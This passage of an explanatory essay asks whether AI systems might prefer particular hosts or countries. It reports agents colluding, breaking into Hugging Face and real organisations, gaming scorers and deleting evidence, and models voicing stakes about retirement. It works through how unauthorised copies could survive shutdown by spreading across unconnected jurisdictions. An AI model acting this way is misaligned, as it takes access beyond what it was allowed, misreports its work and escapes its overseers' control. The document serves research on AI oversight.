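Now the good host is better, and would be even if the chance of that event were only 4 percent. Adding copies can't solve this, because even a hundred poor hosts that all shared the 10 percent risk would give at most a 90 percent chance of survival.

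Hosts in different countries can easily share a risk. Three data centres in three countries may belong to one company, and five American companies hold most of the world's AI compute. The data centres may also depend on the same software. In 2024 a faulty update from one cybersecurity firm grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world (Ortutay 2026, *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*). The similarity of the copies is another shared risk, because investigators who learn to recognise one can probably recognise the rest.

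Some agents could spread without copying any model weights. They would copy only their instructions and notes, and keep using a model that its developer runs. These copies would need almost no storage, but the developer could cut off every copy's access at once.

### Choosing a combination

The best combination usually still includes a good host. Suppose the AI can afford three servers for the year:

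| Where the three servers are | Servers expected to be running after a year | Chance that at least one is |
|---|---|---|
| All in the good host | 2.7 | 90 percent |
| Two in the good host, one in a poor host | 2.4 | 96 percent |
| One in each of three poor hosts | 1.8 | 93.6 percent |

Three poor hosts are worse than the mixture on both measures. An AI that wanted to get the most work done that year would keep everything in the good host, because spreading out lowers the expected total. One that mainly wanted to avoid disappearing would give up some of that work for the extra safety of a server elsewhere.

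A second host's independence from the first can matter more than its quality. Suppose the good host's government has an 8 percent chance of ordering every AI in the country to be switched off, and the host's own problems add about 2 percent to the risk. A second host just as good in the same country would raise the AI's chance of survival only from 90 to 92 percent, since one order would close both. A poor host in an unconnected country, with about a 40 percent chance of closing, would raise it to 96 percent. The second domestic host would be the better choice only if the foreign one were more than about 80 percent likely to close.

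On this reasoning, an AI with a copy in the United States might gain more from a host in China than from a safer one in Canada, because American and Canadian authorities are more likely to act together. But it would have to consider who operates the host as well as where it is, because American law can apply to an American company's operations abroad.

Copying makes a host preference harder to recognise. The same AI could choose a good host for its first copy and a bad one in another country for its second, and a researcher who saw only the second choice would misjudge its preferences. To find a stable tendency, the researcher would have to vary where the AI's other copies were already running and see how its choice changed.

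### What extra copies cost

Somebody has to pay for the compute that each running copy uses. On the iLands platform, AI agents have to pay for their own. By September 2026, 173 of them had gone dormant because they had run out of money, according to the Swedish article *AI föder AI, medan agenter tigger pengar för ”överlevnad”* in Dagens PS. That is a small share of the more than 89,000 agents the company reported in early October. One agent, Wren, offered a local newspaper a 700-word article for $75. On 29 September it wrote in its log that it had resources for five more days and had not yet earned anything. A second copy using the same money would have cut that to two and a half days.

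Copies that run without permission also have to avoid notice. Suppose each copy on a poor host has a 5 percent chance of giving the whole group away, in addition to its 40 percent chance of being shut down on its own. The chance that the AI survives the year with *n* copies is then

0.95ⁿ × (1 − 0.40ⁿ)

This is 57 percent with one copy, 76 percent with two and 80 percent with three, then falls to 79 percent with four and 60 percent with ten. An AI in hiding might therefore do best with only a few copies, while one that had permission could keep adding them as long as it could pay.

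The calculations also assume that the AI cares whether any copy survives. If each copy cares only about itself, it would prefer the good host, because its own chance of surviving on a poor host is 60 percent however many other copies there are. Copies may also come to disagree because they have different experiences, as Dennett's narrator and his duplicate did. In the first example, three poor hosts are no longer better than one good host if the chance that all the surviving copies have abandoned the original goal is more than about 4 percent.

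### Replacing lost copies

The figures so far cover a single year. If the same chances apply every year, the AI's long-term survival depends mostly on whether the remaining copies can replace the lost ones.

| Where the AI runs | Chance of survival after 1 year | After 2 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One good host | 90 percent | 81 percent | 35 percent |
| Three poor hosts, losses replaced every year | 94 percent | 88 percent | 52 percent |
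| The same, with a shared 10 percent risk | 84 percent | 71 percent | 18 percent |
| Three poor hosts, losses never replaced | 94 percent | 74 percent | 2 percent |

Without replacements, three poor hosts are worse than one good host by the second year. So spreading out is a good long-term plan only for an AI that can keep finding new places to run. This is easy if the AI's owner is willing to pay, but an AI acting without permission would have to find new hosts on its own.

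### Could unauthorised copies be kept running?

*AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, an article in The Decoder, reports that in May 2026 AI agents copied a model across machines in four countries, and that the borders made no difference. The security lab Palisade Research had told the agents to do this. Palisade was testing whether they could copy the model, and it chose the machines, so the result is not evidence about which countries they would have favoured. It does support the idea that copies in different jurisdictions would be harder to stop. Palisade's researchers expect that anyone trying to shut down such an agent would face a "jurisdictional nightmare".

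Critics objected that the targets were too easy. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* notes that the researchers had deliberately made the machines vulnerable. Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* quotes Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert, comparing the test environments to "soft jelly". He expected the results to look much less frightening on a company network with even moderate monitoring, where sending 100 gigabytes to every new machine would be very noticeable. Palisade accepts much of this and says strong defences would stop most attempts. The objection about file size is weaker for small models.

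Starting a copy is also only part of the problem. The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* tests four abilities an AI would need: obtaining its weights, setting up copies on other machines, getting money or compute, and keeping the copies running. The models tested in 2025 were good at dealing with companies that rent out compute, but they completely failed the benchmark's identity check and struggled to set up copies that would last. In 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, the best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. This fell to nine groups for the hardest versions of the tasks.

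*RepliBench* concluded that the models did not pose a credible threat of self-replication at the time. Those models are now well out of date, and the institute already saw a clear upward trend and expected the identity-check results to improve. The scores may also have understated the models' abilities, because some models noticed that they were in a simulation and refused to continue, while others skipped steps that seemed unethical. But passing every test would not prove that a model could replicate itself, because the institute tested the parts of the task separately.

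### Paying the bill

Payment and identity checks would give an AI a reason to care who runs its servers, even if it could copy itself freely. Server rental companies usually ask for a means of payment and sometimes for proof of identity, which makes it hard for an AI to get servers without human help, according to Albeu's *Mungesa e qasjes së qëndrueshme në serverë pengon agjentët e IA-së*, an Albanian summary of a late 2026 TechCrunch report. A company with fewer checks would be easier to rent from but might be less reliable, and a copy that couldn't pay its bill would lose its server with either kind of company.

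These checks don't stop an AI that has help. A person could open the account, or could already have given the agent a budget and permission to spend it. The Romanian article *Un AI scăpat de sub control are și el o problemă*, from Playtech, makes this point and adds that an AI might use computers without permission instead of renting them. It would then have no bill to pay, but it would depend on the owners not noticing and removing its copies.

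Zhou and Freeman (2026), who work at Anthropic, consider an extreme version of this in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*. Their experiments suggest that small models may be months away from being able to spread across cheap household devices. By the standards of the first example, each device would be a very poor host, but there would be a great many of them, with no central operator that could switch off every copy.

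Zhou and Freeman expect such a system to spread slowly, with the number of copies taking days to double. If it took three days (an invented figure), defenders would have to remove about a fifth of the copies every day to stop the total from growing. That could be difficult on devices whose owners rarely check them. The Cybernews article *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* mentions a criminal network of more than 1.8 million such devices, which the site reported on in 2025. But people ran that network, and its software didn't need space for an AI model's weights.

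No small model has yet managed the whole process. Zhou and Freeman found that models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. A much larger open model, GLM-5.2, completed a simplified version. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* reports that it was far too big for the devices, so it ran on a separate server and set up a small model on them. If small models keep improving at their past rate, Zhou and Freeman think they could reach the larger model's level by the end of 2026. However, the test was easier than the real world would be.

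Even if a model could survive on household devices, it might run too slowly to get much done. In one of Anthropic's tests, 15 cheap television boxes working together ran a model at 0.39 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second. At that speed, a 500-word answer would take about half an hour. An AI with work to do might therefore keep a few slow copies as backups and try to run its main copy somewhere faster.

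The best place for an unauthorised copy might be the building where the AI already runs. Albeu reports that Matthew Gray of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told TechCrunch that unauthorised copying could be more likely inside an environment already built to run powerful models. The accelerators and software are already there, and the AI wouldn't have to pay an outside company to use them. A copy there could do far more work than one spread across televisions. But it would have the same operator as the original, so the developer could shut both down as soon as it found the copy.

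Copies elsewhere would reduce that risk, and switching off the original might no longer be enough. As of October 2026, however, *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) still classed full escape as hypothetical. By then, AI agents had broken out of their test environments and into other organisations' computers. This shows that they can reach new machines, but not that they can keep copies running there for months.

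## Do today's AI systems show any such preference?

An AI agent that can reach new machines may have no preference about which of them it runs on. Researchers can study current models' preferences by asking the models or observing their behaviour. Both methods have produced evidence, but most of it concerns whether models prefer to keep running and how far they will go to finish a task, and very little concerns countries or hardware.

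### What models say about retirement

Anthropic interviews its models before retiring them. It reports that Claude Sonnet 3.6, in the pilot interview, was generally neutral about its own retirement but asked the company to standardise the interviews and give more help to users who had come to value a particular model. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first to go through the full process. Anthropic has also committed to preserving model weights and says it wants to act on the preferences models express in these interviews where it can.

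Anthropic asks similar questions for its system cards, the documents it publishes about new models. *Model Welfare*, a set of notes on one of these cards, describes how seven versions of Claude rated their feelings about 18 aspects of their situation. Most ratings fell between 3 and 5. Retirement and having no say over their successors scored lowest. But *Model Welfare* adds that Claude finds retirement acceptable if Anthropic archives the weights instead of deleting them.

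That answer fits badly with the idea that a model wants to keep running so it can pursue its goals. An archived model can't prove theorems or do anything else unless somebody starts it again. If the answer reflects a real preference, the model prefers to keep existing as a file, and a disk in any country would satisfy that preference equally well.

It may not reflect a real preference. According to the same notes, Anthropic hopes that Claude will be "robustly content with its overall circumstances and treatment". If the company trains its models towards that aim, they will tend to give contented answers about their circumstances whether or not they are actually content. They would probably give contented answers about their data centre too.

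Anthropic has tried to check whether the answers mean anything. Its system card for Claude Mythos Preview covers automated and manual interviews, along with tests of which tasks the model prefers and how it trades improvements in its own welfare against values it learned in training. The company also published assessments by Eleos AI Research and a clinical psychiatrist. According to *Section 5*, another set of notes, the model's answers were less formulaic than those of earlier models and harder to change by nudging. They also correlated with the results of emotion probes, simple statistical tools used to look for signs of an emotion in the model's internal activity. This makes it less likely that the model was repeating scripted answers, but training could still have shaped both the internal activity and the answers.

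Context can still change the answers substantially. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the model first put the chance that it is a moral patient, a being whose interests matter morally, at 41 percent, compared with 24 percent for Mythos. After Anthropic gave it the draft system card and a lot of internal documentation, its estimate dropped to between 15 and 35 percent. Mowshowitz calls this "stacking the deck", but the documents may have contained relevant information that the model sensibly took into account.

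Asking a model once where it would like to run would reveal little, because the answer might be "Norway" if the prompt included material on hydropower and "the United States" if it included material on data centre security. A researcher would have to repeat the question with different background material and check whether the answer stayed the same.

### Consistent answers

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for preferences in the pattern of many answers rather than in any single one. They gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which included "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and asked which outcome each model preferred. The models had to reply with only "A" or "B".

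Models sometimes favour whichever option comes first, so the researchers asked each question in both orders and averaged the results. A model that always answered "A" would come out as indifferent. But averaging can also hide how much the order affected the answers. If a model picks Norway over Kenya 90 percent of the time when Norway comes first and 50 percent when it comes second, the average is 70 percent. That looks like a moderate preference for Norway, although the order made a difference of 40 percentage points.

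Mazeika and colleagues then fitted a model in which each outcome has an average utility, μ, and a variance, σ², because answers vary from one occasion to the next. The chance of choosing outcome x over outcome y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the two averages are equal, the chance is 50 percent. If they differ by one unit of the combined noise in the denominator, it is 84 percent. The better this formula fits a model's answers, the closer those answers come to a single consistent ranking.

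Mazeika and colleagues also counted cycles, in which a model prefers x to y and y to z but also z to x. If a model chose at random between each pair, a quarter of all groups of three would form cycles, since two of the eight possible sets of answers are cyclic. The rate was below 1 percent in the largest models. They conclude that these models have value systems in a meaningful sense, and report cases in which models valued themselves over humans.

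The low rate of cycles shows that the answers aren't random, but not that they reflect preferences. A geography student who ranked cities by population would also produce no cycles, without necessarily preferring the larger cities. A model that had learned to imitate one consistent sort of person would pass too. A model that must answer "A" or "B" also can't report indifference, and a weak preference can look the same as a strong one if the model is equally consistent about both.

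Mazeika and colleagues say their main method is to elicit stated preferences. The same method would be an easy way to start studying preferences about hosts. Twelve countries make only 66 pairs, so a researcher could find out in an afternoon whether a model ranked them consistently as places to run. This test wouldn't show whether the model would act on its ranking.

### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

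The richest evidence about behaviour comes from an accident. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents through ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must use a particular software vulnerability to retrieve a hidden string called a flag. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 of those attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

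Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that the agents had already worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for getting it the wrong way. Cotra had expected to find that they were trying to steal the answers, which is how the attack looked at first. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents were searching Hugging Face's datasets for solutions that would let them pass, and OpenAI said they were acting "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem".

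METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) supports her account in detail. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, and a colleague from Redwood Research examined about 1,300 transcripts. For 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment, they recorded every apparent reason for joining:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
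|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 of them were mainly to understand the scorer, and about 30 were mainly to find solutions or records. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI wasn't using a scorer that read transcripts. The agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

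None of these reasons is about finding a place to run. The closest is the interest in infrastructure and credentials, which are the kind of resources that instrumental convergence predicts an AI would seek. An agent could use them to set up a copy of itself or to cheat, and most of the recorded activity was about cheating.

The counts are rough. METR had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do the classification and didn't have time to check it closely. Sol was also one of the two models that took part in the attack, although about 95 percent of the agents ran on the other, an unreleased research model. METR noticed that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agents in the transcripts it read. A classifier that reads an agent's written reasoning will also miss any motive the agent didn't write down. Still, 97 out of 100 is a large majority, and it fits how the agents spent the days before the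 attack.

### Borrowed servers and early exits

At one point the agents made something like a choice between hosts. They gained access to a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) that another customer had rented from the cloud provider Modal. They could already reach the internet by a different route, but the sandbox was more convenient, and they used it for research and later for the attack.

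METR describes the AI systems running scripts and sending web requests from this sandbox, which is different from moving there. They favoured the sandbox for what it let them do, and this gave them no reason to care which country it was in.

Some agents also gave up their chance to keep running. The group wanted to learn how scoring worked, and could only find out if an agent submitted its task, which ended its run, or tried something that might crash it. One agent with a very large budget left worried that stopping early would forfeit its own chance. Others urged it to go ahead, and it agreed, reasoning that "Our own utility maybe already near zero," because it believed the scorer would fail it anyway for having seen the flag. Another agent wrote that its gut told it not to throw away its remaining budget, but it too appears to have decided to do the experiment.

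The agent that had set up the main message board pursued the same goal in a different way. When another agent appeared with the same task and a bigger budget, the first agent sent it notes so that it could continue the research. These agents behaved as if they cared more about the work getting done than about which of them did it. Such an agent might tolerate a bad host if another copy had a good one.

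Many of the agents that volunteered were near the end of their budgets or thought they had already failed, so they had little to lose. Their volunteering therefore doesn't show that such agents are indifferent to being shut down. METR also didn't investigate whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances, and its work covered events only up to 13 July. OpenAI reports that agents broke into more of its systems after that date.

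Cotra expects the next step to be a hidden deployment inside an AI company. At the end of August 2026, she thought that within six months frontier agents would probably be capable of setting one up, and that another jump in ambition and cooperation like the one she had just seen could motivate them to try. The agents would then be choosing their own developer as a host.

A commenter on her post suggests a simpler explanation of the July attack, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task and found that communication and concealment helped. An agent that only wants to pass a test has no use for a hidden copy once it has its score, so a copy that kept itself running for weeks afterwards would be much better evidence that the agent wanted a place to run.

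Training could also turn one motive into the other. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI found evidence that its training may have accidentally reinforced some of the behaviour behind the attack. In one training run, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit parts of their surroundings. If training keeps rewarding break-ins, a model might come to value access for its own sake, as the chest-opening agent came to value keys.

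### Anthropic's tests and AISI's

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during cyber tests that it had set up incorrectly (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). One critic, quoted by Fortune (2026), objected to the phrase "going rogue" because the agents "were just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". Goncalves De Oliviera, in *What do the latest “rogue AI” security incidents mean for businesses?*, also urges scepticism about that label and notes that the behaviour arose in capture-the-flag exercises, where the goal is to break into something.

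The critic's description is a fair objection to reading a host preference into the case, although it is a little too generous, since nobody asked the agents to attack real organisations. If a test instructs an agent to attack a target and then fails to keep it inside the test environment, the instruction explains why the agent broke in, and the setup mistake largely explains where.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar experience in the same month. It ran cyber challenges 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs (about 8 percent) agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, and Cyber Daily reports that 17 accounted for almost all of the behaviour. Most came from agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and a couple from those on GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Scientific American. The attempts failed, and AISI knew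 of no resulting harm, according to its technical paper (quoted in Willison, 2026).

Fortune reports that the Mythos agents created fake profiles and deleted evidence of their actions. An AI that wanted to hide a copy of itself on somebody else's server might do both, so we can't infer the goal from the methods alone. The agents were trying to complete a cybersecurity challenge, which explains what they did without assuming they wanted to run on other servers.

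The conditions were also unusually permissive. AISI tests models with open internet access and some safety filters off to see what they are capable of, according to its *Incident Report*. Pinsent Masons points out that the agents had no explicit instructions about what they must not do online. AISI accepts that its design choices partly enabled the behaviour but, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, was still surprised by the agents' initiative.

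The incidents were not minor, however. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) places three of them at Level 2 on its scale for loss of control, because the models broke through boundaries and acted on real systems without specific authorisation. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had by then documented 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions, breaking out of test environments or faking results.

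A researcher could record where the agents went in such cases. The destinations would suggest a preference only if they differed from the machines the agents could most easily reach. American companies run most of the world's AI compute, so agents that reached outside at random would often end up on American-run machines.

### Changing the model underneath

In September 2026, the testing lab Irregular reported that AI agents had changed their own underlying model without a human telling them to (Collins, 2026, *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction*). This resembles a change of host because an agent can keep its instructions and memory while running on a different set of weights.

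If an agent switches to a model that another company runs, the operator and the jurisdiction could both change, but neither changes if it switches between two models on the same server. The agent's reason for switching also matters. An agent that picks a faster model to finish its job is behaving like the one in the earlier example that moved a workload to Oregon because Oregon was cheaper.

A simple follow-up would give agents the same model from two operators at the same price and speed. If the agents still consistently switched to the same operator, differences between models could not explain the switching.

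### A test with two identical hosts

The interviews, the forced choices and the cyber tests all had other purposes. To test for a host preference directly, researchers would have to give the agent a choice of countries or hardware.

Suppose an agent manages a company's computing, and the site where it runs is about to close. It has to move itself and its memory to one of two new sites. It sees the price, speed, outage record and country of each. Both sites are actually the same servers, so no hidden difference in performance can affect the choice. The researchers label the first site "Norway" and the second "Kenya" in half the runs, and swap the labels in the other half.

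The agent might favour Norway for its user's sake, perhaps because the electricity is cleaner or the customers are nearby. The researchers could reduce this problem by giving it work that involves no personal data and customers spread evenly around the world. They could also tell it that the company doesn't mind which country it picks, but emphasising this too much might reveal that it is being tested. It would be safer to place the choice among dozens of routine decisions and to analyse separately any runs in which the agent's reasoning mentions a test.

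In 95 out of 100 experiments of 800 runs each, an agent with no preference would choose Norway between about 46.5 and 53.5 percent of the time. If the agent's true rate were 55 percent, the experiment would have about an 80 percent chance of detecting the preference. Repeating one prompt 800 times would mostly measure a reaction to that prompt, so running 40 different jobs 20 times each would be better.

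The researchers would then raise the price of the favourite. These results are invented:

| Extra cost of Norway | Share of runs in which the agent chooses Norway |
|---|---|
| None | 65 percent |
| 2 percent | 58 percent |
| 4 percent | 50 percent |
| 8 percent | 35 percent |

The agent is indifferent when Norway costs 4 percent more, so the label is worth 4 percent of the bill to it. How strong a preference that shows depends on how much price affects the agent's choices, which the researchers could test by offering it two Norwegian sites at different prices. If the gap is 4 percent, the preference for Norway is mild if the agent picks the cheaper site only 65 percent of the time, but strong if it does so 99 percent of the time. They could also measure the preference in terms of speed, by slowing the favourite down until the agent stopped choosing it.

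The most important comparison is between where the agent moves itself and where it moves an unrelated job, such as video processing. If it sends both to Norway equally often, it probably has a general habit and no particular concern about where it runs. A preference that appears only when the agent itself has to move would be much stronger evidence of such a concern.

The same design can test for preferences between hardware, with two brands of accelerator in place of the countries, or between operators that keep different amounts of control over their customers' agents. One operator could reserve the right to retrain or shut down the agents without notice, while the other promised not to. If the agent prefers the second operator for instrumental reasons, the preference should be strong when its job will take a year and close to zero when the job will take ten minutes. If the length of the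 job makes no difference, a learned habit or a final goal is a better explanation.

A host preference would be well supported if fresh instances of a model kept choosing the same country after researchers swapped the labels, gave something up for it, and did so mainly when the choice affected where they themselves would run. An even split would be evidence against a preference, as would a tendency to pick whichever site came first or a favourite that changed with the wording. An even split would be evidence only about the model tested and the stakes offered, so researchers would have to repeat the experiment with each new generation of models.

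## Who decides where AI runs today, and could that look like a preference?

Outside experiments, people still decide where AI systems run. Developers and cloud companies pick the sites, and governments control what can go there and which chips can enter the country. Some governments also build their own infrastructure. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index by the Washington think tank CNAS, tracks 185 "sovereign AI" projects, of which 59 percent are for infrastructure such as data centres and supercomputers.

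These choices leave AI systems bunched together in a few places, which an outsider could mistake for the systems' own preference.

### What a good site is worth

In *The Compute Coalition*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) modelled what drives companies' choice of country. They estimated the value of a hypothetical 100-megawatt data centre in each of ten countries: Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), the United Kingdom and the United States. Their model covers twelve years of construction costs, chips, electricity, staff, taxes and revenue. It assumes that each chip initially rents for $10 an hour, that customers use 70 percent of the capacity, and that the owner replaces the chips every four years. They averaged the results of two runs, one in which the site waits for a grid connection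 and one in which gas generators supply power until the connection is ready.

In the United States the data centre is worth about $10 billion over its life. Several changes would reduce that:

| Change | Loss in value |
|---|---|
| Opening a year late | $543 million |
| Electricity prices double | $441 million |
| State tax breaks end | $338 million |
| Moderate tariffs on servers | $172 million |
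| A hot climate instead of a cool one | $60 million |

The cost of delay comes almost entirely from the model's discount rate of about 6 percent a year. At that rate, $10 billion that arrives a year late is worth $10 billion ÷ 1.06, or $9.43 billion, a loss of about $570 million. The estimate therefore probably leaves out much of what a delay would cost a developer racing its competitors. Even with that omission, starting a year earlier is worth nine times as much as a cool climate in the model.

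The UAE ranks first and the United States second, followed by Finland and Canada, with India fifth and Germany last. The order largely follows how quickly projects start operating. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a typical project takes 22 months from approval to first operation in the UAE, 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany. If American projects took a year longer, the United States would fall to fifth.

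The top of the ranking is uncertain. The UAE's lead is 3.5 percent of the data centre's value, about what the model deducts for a six-month delay, and the timelines rest partly on judgement. For example, the American projects in the study averaged 13 months with on-site power and 25 with a grid connection, but the study raises these figures to 18 and 30 because queues are getting longer. It reports less confidence in its estimates for other countries.

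GovAI's *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?* finds little difference in cost between sites of the same size in the UAE and the United States. It leaves out the time needed to connect a large site to the grid, so the two results are compatible. GovAI suggests that American companies may be interested in the UAE because of subsidies or to hedge against delays at home.

A company's favourite country can also change quickly. In March 2026 Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a long war would drop the country to sixth. Since November, exporters have also needed an American licence to send advanced chips there unless the deal involves only preapproved companies, according to *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a summary of the new rules by the law firm Holland & Knight. If AI systems ran in the UAE one year and Finland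 the next, the most likely explanation would be that their owners had recalculated where to run them.

### Why a developer might be unable to leave

Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that the American president could stop a leading AI company from moving abroad, and probably would. The author imagines a company that wants to escape the US government's control altogether. Such a company could not keep renting servers from Amazon, because the government could give Amazon orders. It would have to move its chips, staff, money and models abroad.

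American export controls would stop the chips from leaving the country. Moving a controlled chip abroad counts as an export even if nobody sells it, and the president can tighten the rules without asking Congress.

A second law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, lets the president block transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest, if there is an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. A company that moved abroad without its chips would still have to deal with foreign landlords and banks, and an order could block those transactions. The author thinks an order could also cover model weights.

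The company could hardly leave in secret. Smugglers often move chips in batches of a few thousand, but a leading developer would have to move millions, and hundreds or thousands of employees would have to know.

The company also could not easily abandon its hardware and start again. Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which supply most of the computing power that leading AI developers use, have almost all their AI data centres in the United States. Chip makers elsewhere rely on American equipment and software, so the US government could press them not to supply replacements. Major banks would refuse the company's business to protect their own access to the American market.

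The last step is political. Redwood Research expects officials, Congress and the public to support blocking a departure, which it compares to Lockheed Martin announcing a move to Canada.

One reader of the essay asked why a government that lets Nvidia sell chips to China would be so strict. The author replied that chip sales keep the profits in America and can be stopped later, while a company that has left is hard to bring back. Another reader suggested that a company could move to Europe and keep using American data centres. It could, but its AI would still run in America, and the US government could order the operator to switch it off.

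A third reader doubted that export controls covered model weights. This objection is now stronger on paper, because the November rules removed a Biden administration control on weights. But the White House has already used export powers against models. In *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models*, Wheatley (2026) reported in June that the company did this because of an abrupt export ban. Weights may therefore be harder to export than the written rules suggest.

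The most serious objection is that, over several years, the location of today's chips matters less than where companies install new ones. If a developer replaced its chips every four years and from now on installed new ones only abroad, it could shift most of its computing by about 2030 without moving any installed chips. Redwood Research expects the government to resist a gradual move too.

On 20 November 2026, President Trump threatened a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres overseas and said he would not allow a proposed one in Finland (Mollman, 2026, *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*). He had not yet told his own officials. Only Congress can impose such a tax (Tom's Hardware, *Trump wants to ban US companies from building overseas data centers*), and Democrats will control both houses from January.

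Meanwhile, local opposition in the United States is pushing companies abroad. Tom's Hardware counts more than 500 American moratoriums on data centres. Sunnucks's *Data center diaspora* reports that Anthropic has told potential investors it is looking abroad to "reduce concentration risks".

If Redwood Research is broadly right, the largest AI systems will stay in the United States for years, whatever they or their developers would prefer.

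### Owners who go offshore

Smaller operators have more freedom to choose where their AI runs, and some have reasons to use it. In *Offshore*, a Lawfare article, Nussbaum (2023) predicted that AI companies would respond to regulation the way rich people respond to taxes, by spreading their affairs across countries until no single authority could deal with them.

He imagines a firm that wants to sell election misinformation made with an AI model that has no safeguards. Its own country forbids this. So a holding company in Bermuda licenses the algorithm from a firm in Ireland, buys training data from a country with weak privacy law, and runs the model in a leased data centre in Brazil. The profits go to a shell company in Guernsey.

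Nussbaum compares this to shipping. Owners register many of the world's large ships in Panama and Liberia to avoid stricter rules on safety and working conditions. He argues that doing the same with software should be easier, because ships are big and easy to track. He also expects governments to compete for the business, much as they do for company registrations.

The model's owners made every decision, including leasing the servers in Brazil where it ran. If they had leased servers in Bermuda instead, it would have run there. Investigators who found the model in Brazil might still think it had fled there.

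Nussbaum's firm is hypothetical, but owners have since used a simpler version of the method. American export controls keep the best chips out of China, so Chinese companies have rented them in data centres in other countries. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the November rules are mainly meant to stop this. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere will provide computing equivalent to more than roughly 760 H100s to a company headquartered in China or another restricted country.

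The rules apply based on the ultimate parent company, even when it acts through subsidiaries or intermediaries. They can also cover chips already abroad if a data centre starts using them for a restricted customer, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). So a government can sometimes restrict owners who use hardware offshore, at least when they need a lot of it. It is too early to know how well this will work, and a model that runs on a few servers would fall below the threshold.

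### Growth without a preference

AI systems could also gather in one country without any owner deciding to move them there. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 identical agents. The agents earn money, and their operators spend the profits on more copies in the same country. In the first country, slow permits and expensive power limit growth to 10 percent a year. In the second, the number of agents grows by 30 percent a year. After *t* years, the second country's share of all the agents is

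1.3ᵗ / (1.1ᵗ + 1.3ᵗ)

| Years | Agents in the first country | Agents in the second country | Second country's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50 percent |
| 5 | 1,611 | 3,713 | 70 percent |
| 10 | 2,594 | 13,786 | 84 percent |
| 20 | 6,727 | 190,050 | 97 percent |

After ten years, a selection effect has left the second country with about 84 percent of the agents, although none of them has moved or has any view about where to run.

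The growth rates are invented, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe a similar process among companies. A developer whose data centres open sooner has more compute for training and research. That gives it stronger models, which bring in more customers and more money for the next generation of models. The researchers do not measure how much faster AI systems multiply in favourable countries, so nobody knows how strong the effect is.

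The pattern may not last, either. If the second country's grid had room for only 5,000 agents, it would be full in a little over six years, and the first country would catch up about eleven years later. An observer in year seven would see a strong pattern that was already starting to fade.

Selection can also produce real preferences if the agents differ. Suppose training accidentally gives one agent in a hundred the habit of placing its copies in the second country, and the copies inherit this habit. The other agents place theirs in the first. With the same growth rates, agents with the habit make up 5 percent of the total after 10 years, 22 percent after 20 and 60 percent after 30. Most agents would then have a host preference, even though none had ever compared the two countries.

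### Telling the explanations apart

A count of agents in each country can't separate selection from preference, because both predict a crowd in the same place. Other observations could:

| Observation | If selection among identical agents explains the crowd | If the agents prefer the country |
|---|---|---|
| Where the newest agents came from | They are copies of agents already there | Many moved from elsewhere |
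| The two countries start to grow equally fast | Their shares stop changing | The favourite's share keeps rising |
| Agents choose between two equally good hosts | They split evenly | They pick the favourite |
| The favourite becomes more expensive | Growth there slows | Some agents still move in, at a loss |

Operators could collect the first kind of evidence now by recording where each new copy's parent ran and whether a person or an agent chose the copy's destination. Those records would also help rule out the owners' choices as the explanation. The third observation needs an experiment such as the one with two identical hosts.

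The fourth would not detect a purely instrumental preference, because an agent with one would leave once its work went better elsewhere. If agents stayed even when their work would go better elsewhere, that would point to a habit or a final goal.

### An agent with its own cloud budget

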